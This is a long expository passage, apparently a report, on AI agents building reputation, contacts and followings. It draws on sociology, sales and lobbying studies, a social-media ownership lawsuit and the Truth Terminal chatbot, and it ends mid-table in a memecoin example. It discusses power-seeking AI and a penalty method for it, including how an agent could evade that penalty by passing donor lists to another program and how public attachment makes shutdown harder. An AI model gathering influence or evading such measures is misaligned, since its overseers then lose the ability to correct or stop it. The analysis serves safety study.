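# Reputation, contacts and followings built by AI agents in fundraising, sales, negotiation and advocacy

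## What social capital is and why it matters whether an AI agent holds it

Social capital is what a person or agent can get done because others know, trust or follow them. The term comes from sociology, which treats social capital, like money and skill, as something people can build up, draw on and lose. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works on a task over many steps. It writes messages, waits for replies and keeps notes, and it often has access to accounts and sometimes money. Since 2024, companies, charities and hobbyists have used such agents to raise funds, sell, negotiate and campaign.

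Fundraising, sales, negotiation and advocacy succeed by winning people over, and whoever does them well gains more than the sale or the gift. A good fundraiser, for example, ends the year with several hundred people who open her letters. When the fundraiser is an AI agent, it is less clear what those people trust, who is able to write to them, and what else they could be persuaded to do. The answers matter to the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for), who may one day want to replace the agent. They also matter to everyone else, because influence over people is a form of power.

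### Contacts, trust and following

*The Forms of Capital* (Bourdieu, 1986) defines social capital as the actual and potential resources someone can reach through a lasting network of people who know and recognise one another. How much a person has depends on how many of those people they can mobilise and on what each of them owns, knows or can influence. Ten acquaintances who sit on grant committees may be worth more than a hundred who don't. Maintaining the network takes constant effort, such as visiting, giving gifts and remembering birthdays. This effort must not look like a purchase, so it matters when a favour is returned. Returning it immediately makes it a trade, while waiting a year gives gratitude time to develop. An AI agent can write a thousand personal notes in an afternoon, so it can do with almost no effort the work that Bourdieu considered necessary for having a network. The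 people who receive the notes may value them less, though, once they know how little effort they took.

Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, defined social capital by its function, as any feature of the relations between actors that lets one of them achieve something otherwise out of reach. Coleman allowed that an actor could be an organisation as well as a person. Because social capital lies in the relations and not inside the actor, the definition can also cover a program without any claim that the program has feelings or a mind. People need only treat it differently because of their past dealings with it.

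Three things that both writers run together are worth pulling apart here, because an agent can have one without the others.

Contacts are people who will answer when the holder gets in touch. A plumber with the mobile number of a supplier who opens on Sundays has a useful contact, whatever the two think of each other. Trust is a willingness to rely on someone without checking, as when a greengrocer lets a regular customer take the shopping home and pay tomorrow. Coleman's best-known example is the wholesale diamond market in New York, where one merchant would hand another a bag of stones to examine in private, with no formal insurance against a swap. A following is attention from people the holder has mostly never met. When a local restaurant critic praises a noodle bar, strangers queue outside it. Similarly, Bourdieu observed that people with great family names are "known to more people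 than they know" and can therefore turn a chance meeting into a lasting connection with very little work.

Reputation, contacts and followings can each turn into one of the others, or into money, as happened with the online following of the chatbot Truth Terminal. But this isn't certain to happen; a call centre, for example, has many contacts but hardly any trust.

The diamond merchants could trust one another because they lived in the same part of Brooklyn, married into one another's families and prayed at the same synagogues, so a cheat would have lost far more than a customer. Coleman called this closure, meaning that the people who deal with someone also deal with each other, and can compare notes and punish a cheat together. He argued that reputation cannot arise where they have no ties among themselves. An AI agent that writes privately to a thousand donors creates an open network,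 in which the donors know the agent but not each other. A donor who catches it in a lie cannot warn the others, so trust in the agent has to depend on something else, most often the name of the organisation behind it.

### What people attach to, and who holds the keys

Suppose a hospice charity runs a fundraising agent that signs its emails "Robin". Five things lie behind that signature. The model is the trained network that produces the words. Another company probably made it and will soon retire it for a newer version. The persona is Robin's name, voice and public history, which can outlast the model. The accounts and memory are the mailbox, the social media profile, the contact list and the log of what Robin wrote last spring to a widow about her husband's final weeks. The operator runs the agent day to day and can change or stop it, and may be the charity's own staff or an agency it has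 hired. The organisation is the charity itself, whose name is on the bank account.

Attachment here means the object of people's trust or loyalty, which may be the organisation, the persona, or one particular model. Custody is control of the accounts, contact lists, message history and money through which anyone uses social capital. Because attachment depends on what donors think and feel, an outsider can learn about it only by asking them, or by changing something and seeing who leaves. An auditor could establish custody in a morning by checking passwords, contracts and platform permissions.

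Donors may feel loyal to one party while another controls their contact details. The widow may care about Robin and think very little about the charity, while the charity holds every password. If the charity retires Robin, it keeps the widow's address but may lose her gift. Other donors may give purely out of regard for the hospice, without noticing who signs the emails, while the only up-to-date donor list is in a mailbox that the agent alone can open.

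Human employees pose a version of the same problem. Marketing scholars use the term "salesperson-owned loyalty" for a customer's attachment to an individual seller that would survive the seller's move to another firm. But when a person leaves, their voice, memory and judgement leave together. Bourdieu made a similar point about learning and cultivation, which he thought were so bound to the body that they die with the person who has them. An AI agent's operator can separate these things more easily. The operator can replace the model behind Robin overnight, keep the mailbox and tell nobody, or keep the model and drop the name. Each change tests a different attachment, so "the donors trusted the AI" is too vague to be much use.

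### Why influence over people counts as power

Groups worried about the people they sent to speak for them long before AI agents existed. Bourdieu described how a family, party or association concentrates its standing in a single delegate, who can then do far more than his own resources would allow. But the delegate can also use this power over the group that lent it to him, and even against it. Bourdieu thought that delegation itself creates a risk of embezzlement, and that the danger is greatest when the group is large and its members weak. Formal delegation gives the group some protection against scandal, but this protection also depends on the delegates, because the recognised spokesmen have the authority to expel members who embarrass the group.

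In AI safety, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. A following fits this definition, since a thousand people who open an agent's letters are useful whether the agent wants to protect whales or sell timeshares. Carlsmith's central hypothesis is that a system that can plan, and that understands what power would do for it, has a reason to gain and keep power almost regardless of its final goal. He lists human labour as one route to power, which the system might secure through payment, promises, persuasion or threats. He lists social influence separately, and includes in it lobbying, steering political and moral debate, and supporting chosen candidates or companies.

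The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier listed social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" in his book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises how an AI could use it: to escape human control, to get support and to encourage the actions it wants. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together, and a program that writes good appeals for a hospice is nowhere near that. The same guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Fundraising supports his objection to some extent, because even the best letter-writer can't raise money without a bank account to receive it.

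Carlsmith offered his list partly to show the obstacles, and stressed that seeking power is a long way from getting it. But an agent that wins people over can gain influence without seeking it, simply by doing its job well. Robin's donors grow fond of Robin whether or not anything in the model favours that result. Whoever controls the persona next can use that fondness, including an operator with other plans, a thief with the password, or a later model with worse aims. The fondness also makes correction harder. Carlsmith's example of an easy correction is a laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. No one outside the laboratory would miss that system, whereas a charity that shut down Robin would have to answer letters from donors.

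### A penalty for gaining power

One response is to forbid particular abuses, but a designer would have to think of them all beforehand. Another is to build a power penalty into the agent's objective: a term that lowers its score when its ability to achieve other goals grows. The best-known formula for this comes from a slightly different problem. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, started from the fact that designers often specify the wrong reward and notice only afterwards. If the agent has by then smashed the expensive machine, correcting its goal comes too late. They therefore proposed that an agent pursue its task while leaving its ability to pursue other goals roughly where it was, and called the method attainable utility preservation. Its score for an action is:

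R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here s is the current state of the world, a is the action the agent is considering, and ∅ is doing nothing. R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task. The designer also supplies auxiliary rewards, R₁, R₂ and so on, each of which stands for another goal the agent might have had. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for goal i, the most reward of that kind the agent could collect from now on if it took action a and then pursued goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. The vertical bars give the size of each difference, ignoring its sign, and Σᵢ adds these sizes over all the auxiliary goals.

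Dividing by SCALE, the total the agent could attain by first doing nothing, turns the penalty into a proportion, so it doesn't matter whether a designer counts an auxiliary goal in dollars or cents. This scale requires all auxiliary rewards to be positive. The parameter λ, which is zero or more, sets the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as a measure of how much the designers suspect their own reward is wrong.

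The method was tested in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without, for instance, wedging a crate in a corner or disabling its own off-switch. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. This is encouraging because it suggests that designers worried about influence need not guess which other cause a fundraising agent might one day turn to. But grid worlds are poor models of fundraising, since the only people in them are one who paces back and forth and one who is due to receive a pallet.

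It may seem strange to penalise change in both directions, when the worry is about gains. The reason has to do with shutdown. If the agent expects that doing nothing will lead to someone switching it off, then hiding in the factory raises its attainable utilities compared with doing nothing, and a rule against losses alone would let it hide. Turner and colleagues wanted a measure that would catch this, and absolute change does. So does a variant that penalises only gains:

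PENALTY⁺(s, a) = Σᵢ max(Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅), 0)

The expression max(x, 0) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so the agent receives no penalty for an action that leaves it less able to pursue other goals. This gains-only version is probably better for social capital. An agent that passes its followers on to the charity gives up power, and the absolute measure would penalize it for doing so. But the gains-only version ignores damage. It would not penalize an agent that pestered its donors until they stopped giving to anyone, because the agent would have reduced its own options.

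### A worked example: 1,000 donors

All the numbers in this example are invented. A charity sets its agent a target of $50,000, and the agent meets it by winning 1,000 donors who give $50 each. The task reward for hitting the target is 1. The only auxiliary goal is to raise money for some other cause. An agent that had sat idle throughout the campaign could still raise $10,000 for that cause from scratch, and this amount is the SCALE. Let λ be 0.2.

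In one arrangement, the agent writes as Robin, tells stories about itself and builds up a public profile. Of the 1,000 donors, 30% would follow Robin to the other cause, so the sum the agent could raise for that cause goes up by 300 × $50, or $15,000. The penalty is 0.2 × 15,000 / 10,000 = 0.30, which leaves a score of 0.70. In the other, the agent writes in the charity's name and only 3% of donors would follow it. The sum it could raise for the other cause goes up by $1,500, so the penalty is 0.03 and the score is 0.97. The charity receives $50,000 either way, so the task reward alone is the same for both campaigns.

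The example so far assumes that the charity keeps the donor list, so the agent can reach only loyal followers, who would see a new appeal on its public profile. If the agent also controls the list, it can write to everybody, including people with no particular feeling for it. Suppose that one in ten of those people would give $50 to any well-made appeal. That adds 70 donors and $3,500 under the Robin campaign, and 97 donors and $4,850 under the campaign in the charity's name.

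| Arrangement | Task reward | Rise in what the agent could raise for another cause | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% would follow, charity keeps the list | 1 | $15,000 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3% would follow, charity keeps the list | 1 | $1,500 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 30% would follow, agent controls the list | 1 | $18,500 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 3% would follow, agent controls the list | 1 | $6,350 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

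Holding the list matters more when donors' attachment is weak. It raises the attainable sum by about a quarter in the Robin campaign and more than quadruples it in the other. If the charity held the public profile as well as the list, the 300 loyal donors would be just as loyal, but Robin would have no way to reach them, so most of the $15,000 would have to be left out of the calculation.

The example also shows how much extra money a charity might forgo by being cautious. Suppose the personal style raises more, the same 30% of the money is ready to move, and the charity keeps the list. Robin would then have to bring in about $69,300, or 39% above target, to match the score of the campaign in the charity's name. If λ were 0.02 instead of 0.2, an extra 3% would be enough. The result therefore depends heavily on λ, whose value the formula does not set.

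Comparing an agent's actions with doing nothing has a subtler problem when the comparison covers too short a period. An agent that idles for one day can start courting the same donors the next morning, so a one-day comparison finds almost no gain in power from courting them now. Turner and colleagues found the same problem with an off-switch. In their illustration, an agent that disables the switch incurs a penalty of 1, whereas comparison with an actual shutdown would give 250 at the discount rate they used. They fixed this by looking several steps ahead, both for when the agent acts and for when it does nothing. The donor example does the same by comparing a whole campaign of activity with a whole campaign of idleness. Relationships build up slowly, so any real penalty on social capital would need a long horizon.

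It would also need the 30%. No agent can observe that figure directly, and a charity would have to survey its donors or wait until it replaced Robin. A capable agent might also evade the measurement, for instance by giving the list to a second program with the same aims. The sum it could raise alone would then stay the same, while the two together could raise a lot. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the method from grid worlds to more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, which are still very different from a mailing list. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted it to language-model agents. It replaces the attainable utilities with scores from a panel of overseers, which may be smaller models, and it raises λ after each bad outcome and lowers it after good ones. Overman and Bayati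 tested this on code editing and on games scored for ethical violations. In principle, one of the overseers could score how much of an audience an agent is gathering for itself.

### Four questions for every case

Nobody has computed a power penalty for the agents in the following chapters. Four questions about the quantities used to compute it can still help readers interpret what happened to those agents.

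People who dealt with an AI agent may have trusted the organisation, the persona or one particular model. Their behaviour when one of these changed is stronger evidence of which they trusted than their own explanations.

An agent may have sole custody of a mailbox, as the only party with the credentials, or it may use one that a human can close at any moment. Custody of money is a separate question, because a platform may let an agent ask for donations but pay them straight to a charity.

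Giving a new model the old agent's name, giving the old model a new name, and shutting the agent down are different tests of what its followers are attached to. If a successor keeps the whole following, the followers were probably never attached to the particular model, or they did not notice the change.

Social capital built for one purpose is easily used for another. Coleman described a social club of monotype operators in the New York printers' union that became an employment exchange, and later kept a defeated union party going while the party was out of office. The club was founded for neither purpose, but it could serve both because its members already knew one another. Whether an AI agent could use its standing for ends its principals had not set depends on how many people would go along with a new request, and on whether the agent could make the request before anyone stopped it.

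## Salespeople, lobbyists and influencers: what leaves when the person leaves

When a salesperson resigns, some customers leave too, and managers want to know in advance how many. The evidence on human salespeople, lobbyists and influencers is older and better than the evidence on AI agents, because people in these jobs were changing employers long before AI agents existed. Researchers can also use departures to measure attachment by counting who stays.

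### Loyalty to the seller and loyalty to the firm

A factory buyer who has ordered safety gloves from the same supplier for six years may like the gloves or Dave, the salesperson who delivers them. If the supplier asks whether she plans to keep ordering, she will say yes in either case, so the supplier has to ask about Dave separately to detect any salesperson-owned loyalty.

A team led by the marketing scholar Robert Palmatier tried to measure whether customers were loyal to the salesperson or the firm before any salesperson left. According to the University of Washington, where Palmatier taught, the researchers surveyed business customers and the salespeople who served them, in industries including electronics, industrial safety and telecommunications, and matched their answers into 362 pairs. On average the buyers had dealt with their salesperson for 6.2 years and with the firm for 9.7,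 so many had probably been through a change of salesperson.

Loyalty to the salesperson had a larger effect on customers' behaviour and on financial results, such as sales, than loyalty to the company. It also made the company more vulnerable if the salesperson moved to a competitor. Palmatier warned that managers usually measure only loyalty to the company, and that a high score can give them "a false sense of security" when most of that loyalty is to the salesperson.

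The team also compared three ways of courting customers. Social programmes, which offer meals, entertainment, gifts and special status, strengthened the customer's relationship with the salesperson but had no effect on the relationship with the firm. Structural programmes offer things customers would struggle to arrange themselves, such as electronic order processing or customised packaging. These tied customers to the firm, unless customers thought the salesperson decided who got them. Discounts and free products did little for either relationship, and they harmed the one with the firm when customers believed the salesperson was handing them out. Palmatier suspected that salespeople often present a discount as a personal favour, granted against company policy, which would leave the customer grateful to the salesperson for money the firm has given up.

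The same benefit can therefore build a customer's attachment to either the salesperson or the firm, depending on who gets the credit. Palmatier advised firms whose salespeople rarely leave to use social programmes, which increase sales the most. Firms with high turnover should offer structural benefits instead, giving up some sales now to lose fewer when salespeople leave. They should also control what customers hear about where those benefits come from.

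Loyalty to a seller can also strengthen loyalty to the firm, however. *Unpacking the black box of multifocused customer loyalty* examined 900 salesperson–customer pairs in China at Amway, a direct-selling company, and identified four ways this happens. In affect transfer, warm feelings about the seller spread to the company. In social influence, roughly, customers pick up the seller's own regard for the company. In behavioural sensemaking, customers look back at their purchases and conclude that they must like the firm. In perceived entitativity, customers see the seller and the firm as a single unit. These findings are reassuring for a company whose sellers stay, but they don't show how much of the loyalty to the firm would last after a seller left. Amway's customers may also be unusual, since direct sellers often promote the company along with its products.

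### What a departure costs

When a sales representative leaves, the firm usually hands the customers to an existing representative or a new hire. Huanhuan Shi and colleagues used actual departures to study how much business the firm loses as a result in *Sales representative departures & customer reassignment strategies in business-to-business markets* (2017). At one Fortune 500 company, annual sales to a customer were 13% to 17% lower a year after the change, according to the American Marketing Association's *Avoiding Revenue Losses When Sales Reps Leave* (2019). The lost sales came to more than $10 million in the year studied.

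The fall reflects more than salesperson-owned loyalty. Some customers may have followed the old representative to another firm, while others may have bought less because the new one didn't know when they restock. New hires were worse than experienced representatives at preventing losses, which suggests that know-how accounts for part of the fall. But even if all the lost sales had gone with the departing representative, the company would have kept more than four-fifths of the business. By comparison, 30% of donors in the invented example would have followed the agent that wrote under its own name.

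A change of salesperson can raise revenue. The American Marketing Association's *Disruptions of Salesperson-Customer Relationships* describes research in which a replacement asked customers afresh what they needed and offered them products to match. A salesperson who has served the same customers for years may no longer ask. The researchers thought managers might occasionally break up a relationship on purpose, but they urged extreme caution. Total revenue rose only where the relationship favoured a change and a suitable replacement was available, and the policy could demoralise the sales staff.

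### Lobbyists whose senator leaves

Lobbying offers a cleaner test, because the relationship often ends for reasons that have little to do with the lobbyist. Many American lobbyists used to work for a politician. Nancy Taylor, for example, had been health-policy director on a Senate committee under Orrin Hatch. In 2007 her colleagues told a magazine that she would keep bringing in business as long as Hatch was in the Senate. Lobbyists themselves often prefer to say that people with government experience succeed because they are able and know how government works.

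In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen separated the two explanations by studying what happens to a former aide's lobbying revenue when her senator leaves office. She keeps her ability and knowledge but no longer has an old boss in power. If clients were paying for what she knows, her revenue should barely change.

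The researchers took the reports that lobbying firms had to file every six months between 1998 and 2008, and matched them with the careers of 1,113 former congressional staffers. During this period 88 of these lobbyists lost a connection in the Senate and 145 lost one in the House of Representatives. About half of the exits were voluntary retirements, and election defeats were the next largest group. The model was:

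log R(i, t) = α(i) + β × P(i, t) + θ × X(i, t) + γ(g, t) + ε(i, t)

R(i, t) is the revenue of lobbyist i in half-year t. P(i, t) is the number of politicians still in office for whom the lobbyist once worked, which is one or none for most lobbyists. The term α(i) absorbs everything about a lobbyist that stays the same, including talent. X(i, t) covers experience as a lobbyist, which grows over time. The term γ(g, t) allows revenue to rise and fall separately for each group g, such as former aides to Senate Democrats, which separates the effect of a party losing its majority from the effect of a lobbyist losing one connection. The term ε(i, t) is whatever remains unexplained. Because α(i) absorbs fixed differences, the estimate of β comes from comparing lobbyists whose connections changed with similar lobbyists whose connections did not.

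When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24% of their revenue, or about $182,000 a year for the median former staffer. Revenue here is the full value of every contract the lobbyist worked on, including those shared with colleagues, not the lobbyist's own pay. It showed no clear trend before the senator left and dropped in the first six months afterwards. Three years later it was still about 20% down, so other contacts had not made up for the loss.

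The size of the drop depended on what the politician had controlled:

| Politician's committee on leaving Congress | Fall in the former aide's revenue |
|---|---|
| Senate Finance | 36% |
| Senate Appropriations | 31% |
| House Ways and Means | 35% |
| House Appropriations | No clear effect |
| Neither of the chosen committees, in either chamber | No clear effect |

All the chosen committees deal with taxes or spending, so they attract a lot of lobbying. If a former aide's old boss had sat on none of them, his departure made no measurable difference to her income, though he might have been just as fond of her. The value of a relationship in this market depended on what the other person could do.

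The study also shows social capital leaving an organisation. The aide made the connection while on a public salary, then left and sold private clients access to the politician. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues call such a connection a perishable asset, because it lasts only while the politician holds office. They therefore thought that "cooling-off" rules, which make officials wait before they can lobby, could make a lobbying career much less appealing, since the connection would lose some of its useful life during the wait. The estimate probably understates what connections are worth, because it covers only one relationship with a former employer and ignores everyone else the aide met at work.

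### Whom lobbyists know and what they know

After a 24% fall, 76% of the revenue remains, and some of that must come from knowledge. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) compared contacts with knowledge directly, using the records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as an expert on an issue if at least a quarter of her work each year, measured in dollars, concerned it, and as connected to a politician if she had given money to his campaign.

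For the second measure, the researchers treated donations as a sign of ties that already existed, because the median donation of $500 cannot by itself buy a lasting relationship. This measure misses many real connections. Among 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 38.6% had donated to the relative.

Even so, it predicted which issues lobbyists took up next. If a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, the lobbyists connected to him became more likely to work on defence. Connected pairs shared between 17% and 77% more new issues than the average pair, depending on how strictly the researchers controlled for other differences. A lobbyist who sold only expertise would have had little reason to change subject when one politician changed committee. The researchers found no such pattern when the lobbyist and politician belonged to opposite parties.

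About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a given politician came from the other party, and the share was about 9 percentage points higher among specialists. Politicians who wanted only favours from their friends would have no obvious reason to cross party lines more often for experts, but those who wanted good information would, because two advisers with opposite biases can check each other's claims.

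Clients paid more for connections than for expertise. A lobbying contract brought in 8% to 10% more if someone on the team had a relevant connection, and 3% to 5% more if someone was a relevant specialist. This may be because specialists are easier for a firm to replace. When an issue became busy, non-specialists moved into it, and the specialists' average earnings did not rise. Lobbyists could not acquire connections as easily. Republican lobbyists earned up to 30% more than Democratic ones while Republicans held power, and the gap shrank when they lost it.

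Bertrand and colleagues doubt that connected lobbyists only pass on information, because their fees are too high for that. They think it more likely that these lobbyists make the information more credible. John Boehner, then a leading Republican in the House, said in 2006 that many lobbyists were complete mysteries to the members they visited, and that without long-standing personal relationships members could not tell the honest ones from the rest. This kind of trust is in a particular person and builds over years, so a lobbying firm can't easily transfer it to a colleague.

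### An influencer's followers: JLM Couture v. Gutman

Salespeople and lobbyists keep much of their social capital in other people's memories, while influencers keep theirs in password-protected accounts that two parties can fight to control. The bridal designer Hayley Paige Gutman had well over a million followers on Pinterest and Instagram, according to her lawyers at Haynes Boone (2024). She signed an employment agreement with the wedding-dress company JLM Couture in 2011. She opened the Pinterest account that year and the Instagram account in 2012, both under the name @misshayleypaige. She mixed posts about the company's dresses with posts about her own life, a strategy JLM called the "personal glimpse". Other employees helped run the accounts.

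Gutman's contract gave JLM her designs and the right to use her name in trade, and restricted her from competing with the company or soliciting its customers. But it did not cover who owned social media accounts, as *Who Owns Social Media Accounts*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Carmody, points out. In 2019, after talks about a new contract failed, Gutman changed the passwords and refused to give JLM access. JLM sued in December 2020.

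The trial court eventually gave JLM exclusive control of the accounts while the case continued. The Fashion Law's *2nd Cir. Sides with Hayley Paige (in Part) in Fight Over Social* (2024) lists the six factors the court used, including whether the username reflected the business, whether the account linked to the company's other pages, what the account was for, and whether other employees helped to manage it. Because all six concern how the account was used and presented, an employee who starts using a personal account for work might gradually lose it under this test.

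On 17 January 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the test. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on who owns a social media account, and it held that judges should treat an account like any other property, by asking who owned it when it was created and whether that owner ever transferred it. If Gutman had opened the accounts with her personal information and for personal use, they were hers "no matter how the Disputed Accounts may have been used later", even though colleagues had helped her and JLM had rights in particular posts. Justia's case summary, *JLM Couture, Inc. v. Gutman* (2024), explains that the appeals court also faulted the trial court for not considering whether a five-year restriction on competing was reasonable.

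In *Courts Still Have No Clue How to Determine Who Owns Social Media* (2024), the law professor Eric Goldman objected that the rule requires judges to identify the original owner but gives them no method for doing so. He considered sharing a password with colleagues "a pretty big clue" about ownership, and he doubted whether anyone can separate an influencer's personal profile from her professional one. His criticism is fair where someone opens an account for mixed reasons, as Gutman probably did. But the rule has the practical advantage that the parties can settle ownership in writing on the day the account opens, before it has any followers.

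In May 2024 the trial court applied the new rule. According to Dechert's *From Creation to Control* (2024), the judge found that Gutman had opened the accounts in her own name and at least partly for herself, and that JLM could not point to any transfer. But Eric Goldman's blog records that the judge also barred her from competing for five years, which would have made a million followers interested in wedding dresses much less useful to her. The parties settled within a week. Gutman paid JLM $263,000 for the accounts, trademarks, copyrights, websites and her freedom to compete, so the payment doesn't show what the followers alone were worth.

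The court's rule settles who owns an account without asking whether the followers cared about Gutman or about the dresses, so a company could own an account whose audience has already left with the designer. Companies can use contracts to avoid a dispute like Gutman's and to restrict what a former employee does next, but no clause can make brides prefer the company's next designer. Herrick's *Recent Second Circuit Decision Highlights Risks for Companies Related to Ownership of*, another law firm's advice, recommends an express clause that assigns accounts, usernames and content to the company, and a requirement that staff open accounts only with company email addresses. A non-solicitation clause restricts a former employee's approaches to the firm's customers, and a non-compete clause keeps her out of the market for a time. New York courts enforce a non-compete clause only if it lasts a reasonable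 time and the employer needs it to protect a legitimate interest.

### How an AI agent differs from an employee who leaves

If a charity owns an AI agent's name, mailbox, donor list and message log, evidence about people who change jobs probably overstates the risk that the agent will take customers with it, because none of these leave with the underlying model. Often, though, someone else will hold some of them. If a marketing agency opened the agent's social media account in its own name, the charity might have to prove a transfer under the Second Circuit's rule, and platforms have further rules about AI-run accounts.

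The sales figures are more relevant when the vendor that supplies a model withdraws it, because customers then face a new correspondent, as they did at the Fortune 500 company. A salesperson's departure affects one group of customers, but a vendor's decision can change the correspondent for every customer of every organisation that uses the model. Unlike a human replacement, the new model may write under the same name with the complete message history in front of it. Some of the 13% to 17% loss came from new salespeople not knowing their customers, and a good message log should reduce that part. Customers who find out that the charity has quietly replaced their correspondent may react worse than Dave's customers, who knew that he had gone.

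Because vendors replace their models often, an organisation that uses an AI agent resembles a firm with high sales turnover. Palmatier would then advise it to offer structural benefits and make clear that they come from the organisation. A hospice might let donors change their monthly gift easily, or send them tax receipts automatically. It should be wary of an agent that writes, "I've talked the team into giving you a private tour", because the donor would thank the agent for the hospice's generosity, as customers thanked salespeople for the firm's discounts.

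Copying has no close human parallel. A company that hires away a rival's best salesperson deprives the rival of her, but a vendor can supply the same model to both companies at once. A customer who likes the model's manner could then find it at the competitor too, although the competitor's copy would have no record of last spring's late delivery unless it also had the message history. The organisation's contract with the vendor or agency therefore has to cover some of what an employment contract would, including who keeps the history when the service ends and whether anyone else may use the same persona. A non-compete clause against the model itself would make little sense unless the organisation could afford exclusive use of it.

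The lobbying studies suggest that connections could become more valuable as AI makes expertise easier to get. If any trade association can have a program read a drug-patent bill overnight, knowing the bill will give few lobbyists an advantage, and a legislator's willingness to return a call will matter more. A legislator might become more willing to respond to an agent whose briefings had been reliable for years, and whoever controlled the agent's name and accounts could then use that access for another client. The agent would still lose part of its value when the legislator left office.

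## Truth Terminal: an online following that turned into money

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts jokes, obscenities and amateur philosophy on X (formerly Twitter). Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, put it online in June 2024 as an experiment, not to sell anything or raise money for a cause. Four months later, its cryptocurrency wallet held coins worth more than a million dollars, mostly gifts from strangers. JLM Couture could at least argue that Gutman had gathered her followers while working for the company, but nobody had hired Truth Terminal, so no contract settled who should benefit from its following.

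### How Ayrey made the bot

In March 2024 Ayrey set up a website called Infinite Backrooms, where two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus talked to each other without a human taking part. They produced about 9,000 conversations, according to Pirate Wires, a technology publication that profiled Ayrey in 2025. In one, the models made up a religion about "goatse", an obscene picture from the early web. Ayrey thought the joke would spread.

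Ayrey next tried to build an AI copy of himself that could talk to Claude indefinitely. According to Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the research organisation CIP, Ayrey fine-tuned the open model Llama 70b, training it further on a smaller collection of text that he put at perhaps 500 megabytes. By mistake, his code gave far too much weight to moments when Claude had refused his requests. According to Pirate Wires, the result sounded like Ayrey as a teenage troll on internet forums. The persona that people later followed was therefore partly an accident. Because Llama is an open model, no vendor could withdraw it, whereas vendors do withdraw the models behind many commercial agents.

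The account's first post, on 17 June 2024, read "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths", according to *Truth Terminal* (2024), an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. Other sources date the launch to spring or July, but June is better supported because the entry reproduces the post itself.

### Andreessen's $50,000

On 8 July Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, shared a post by Ayrey about what the bot would do with $5 million, and added "FREE @truth_terminal". The bot replied with its plan, and the two began to negotiate in public. The bot asked for money for a processor, "AI tunings" and financial security. Andreessen agreed to a single grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Ayrey confirmed the money had arrived, and lists a token launch among the projects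 the grant was to support. An executive at the crypto exchange Coinbase offered to help set up a secure wallet.

It is unclear how many followers the bot had won by itself at this point. Pirate Wires reports that it gained 8,000 in its first week and that Andreessen was among the first few dozen. The Information, a technology news site, reports that it had only a few dozen until Andreessen followed it, joked with it and drew attention to it. If The Information's account is right, much of the early following came from Andreessen's reputation rather than the bot's jokes. A famous investor can quickly give a stranger an audience, much as the people with great family names in Bourdieu's account could turn a chance meeting into a connection.

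The account had 63,400 followers in October 2024, according to the Daily Dot, and about a quarter of a million in 2025. So roughly three-quarters of the 2025 followers arrived after the bot had become known for making money, and some of them presumably hoped to make money themselves.

### How a memecoin turns attention into wealth

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke. Its value depends largely on hype among small investors and on the "lore" around the joke, according to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024). It usually gives its owner no share of any business, so people buy it hoping to sell it for more.

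During the summer and autumn of 2024, Truth Terminal posted repeatedly about goatse. It described an imaginary species called "Goatseus Maximus" and promised to keep writing about it until it existed. An anonymous user of pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a memecoin, then made a coin with that name and the ticker GOAT. Someone tagged the bot in a post about the coin, and on 10 October the bot's account endorsed it. Ayrey denied having created the coin. *Truth Terminal*, from Andreessen's firm, credited an anonymous developer (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024).

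According to *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026), pump.fun sets a new coin's price with a formula called a bonding curve. The price rises more and more steeply as people buy the coin, so later buyers get fewer coins for the same money. The site charges a 1% fee, and each trade pushes the coin's name back onto the front page.

A simple invented curve shows why early buyers need somebody with an audience. Let q be the number of coins that buyers hold, in millions, and let the price of a further million be:

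P(q) = q² dollars

Raising the number of coins held from a to b then costs (b³ − a³) / 3 dollars, and anyone who sells back moves down the same curve. Suppose an early buyer takes 10 million coins and sends one million to a popular bot. The bot mentions the coin, its followers buy 10 million, and then everybody sells in turn. Ignoring fees, the money moves as follows:

| Step | Coins held afterwards | Money paid or received |
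|---|---|---|
| Early buyer buys 10 million | 10 million | Pays $333 |
| Early buyer gives the bot 1 million | 10 million | Nothing |
| Followers buy 10 million | 20 million | Pay $2,333 |
| Early buyer sells 9 million | 11 million | Receives $2,223 |
| Followers sell 10 million | 1 million | Receive $443 |
| Bot's wallet sells 1 million | 0 | Receives $0.33 |

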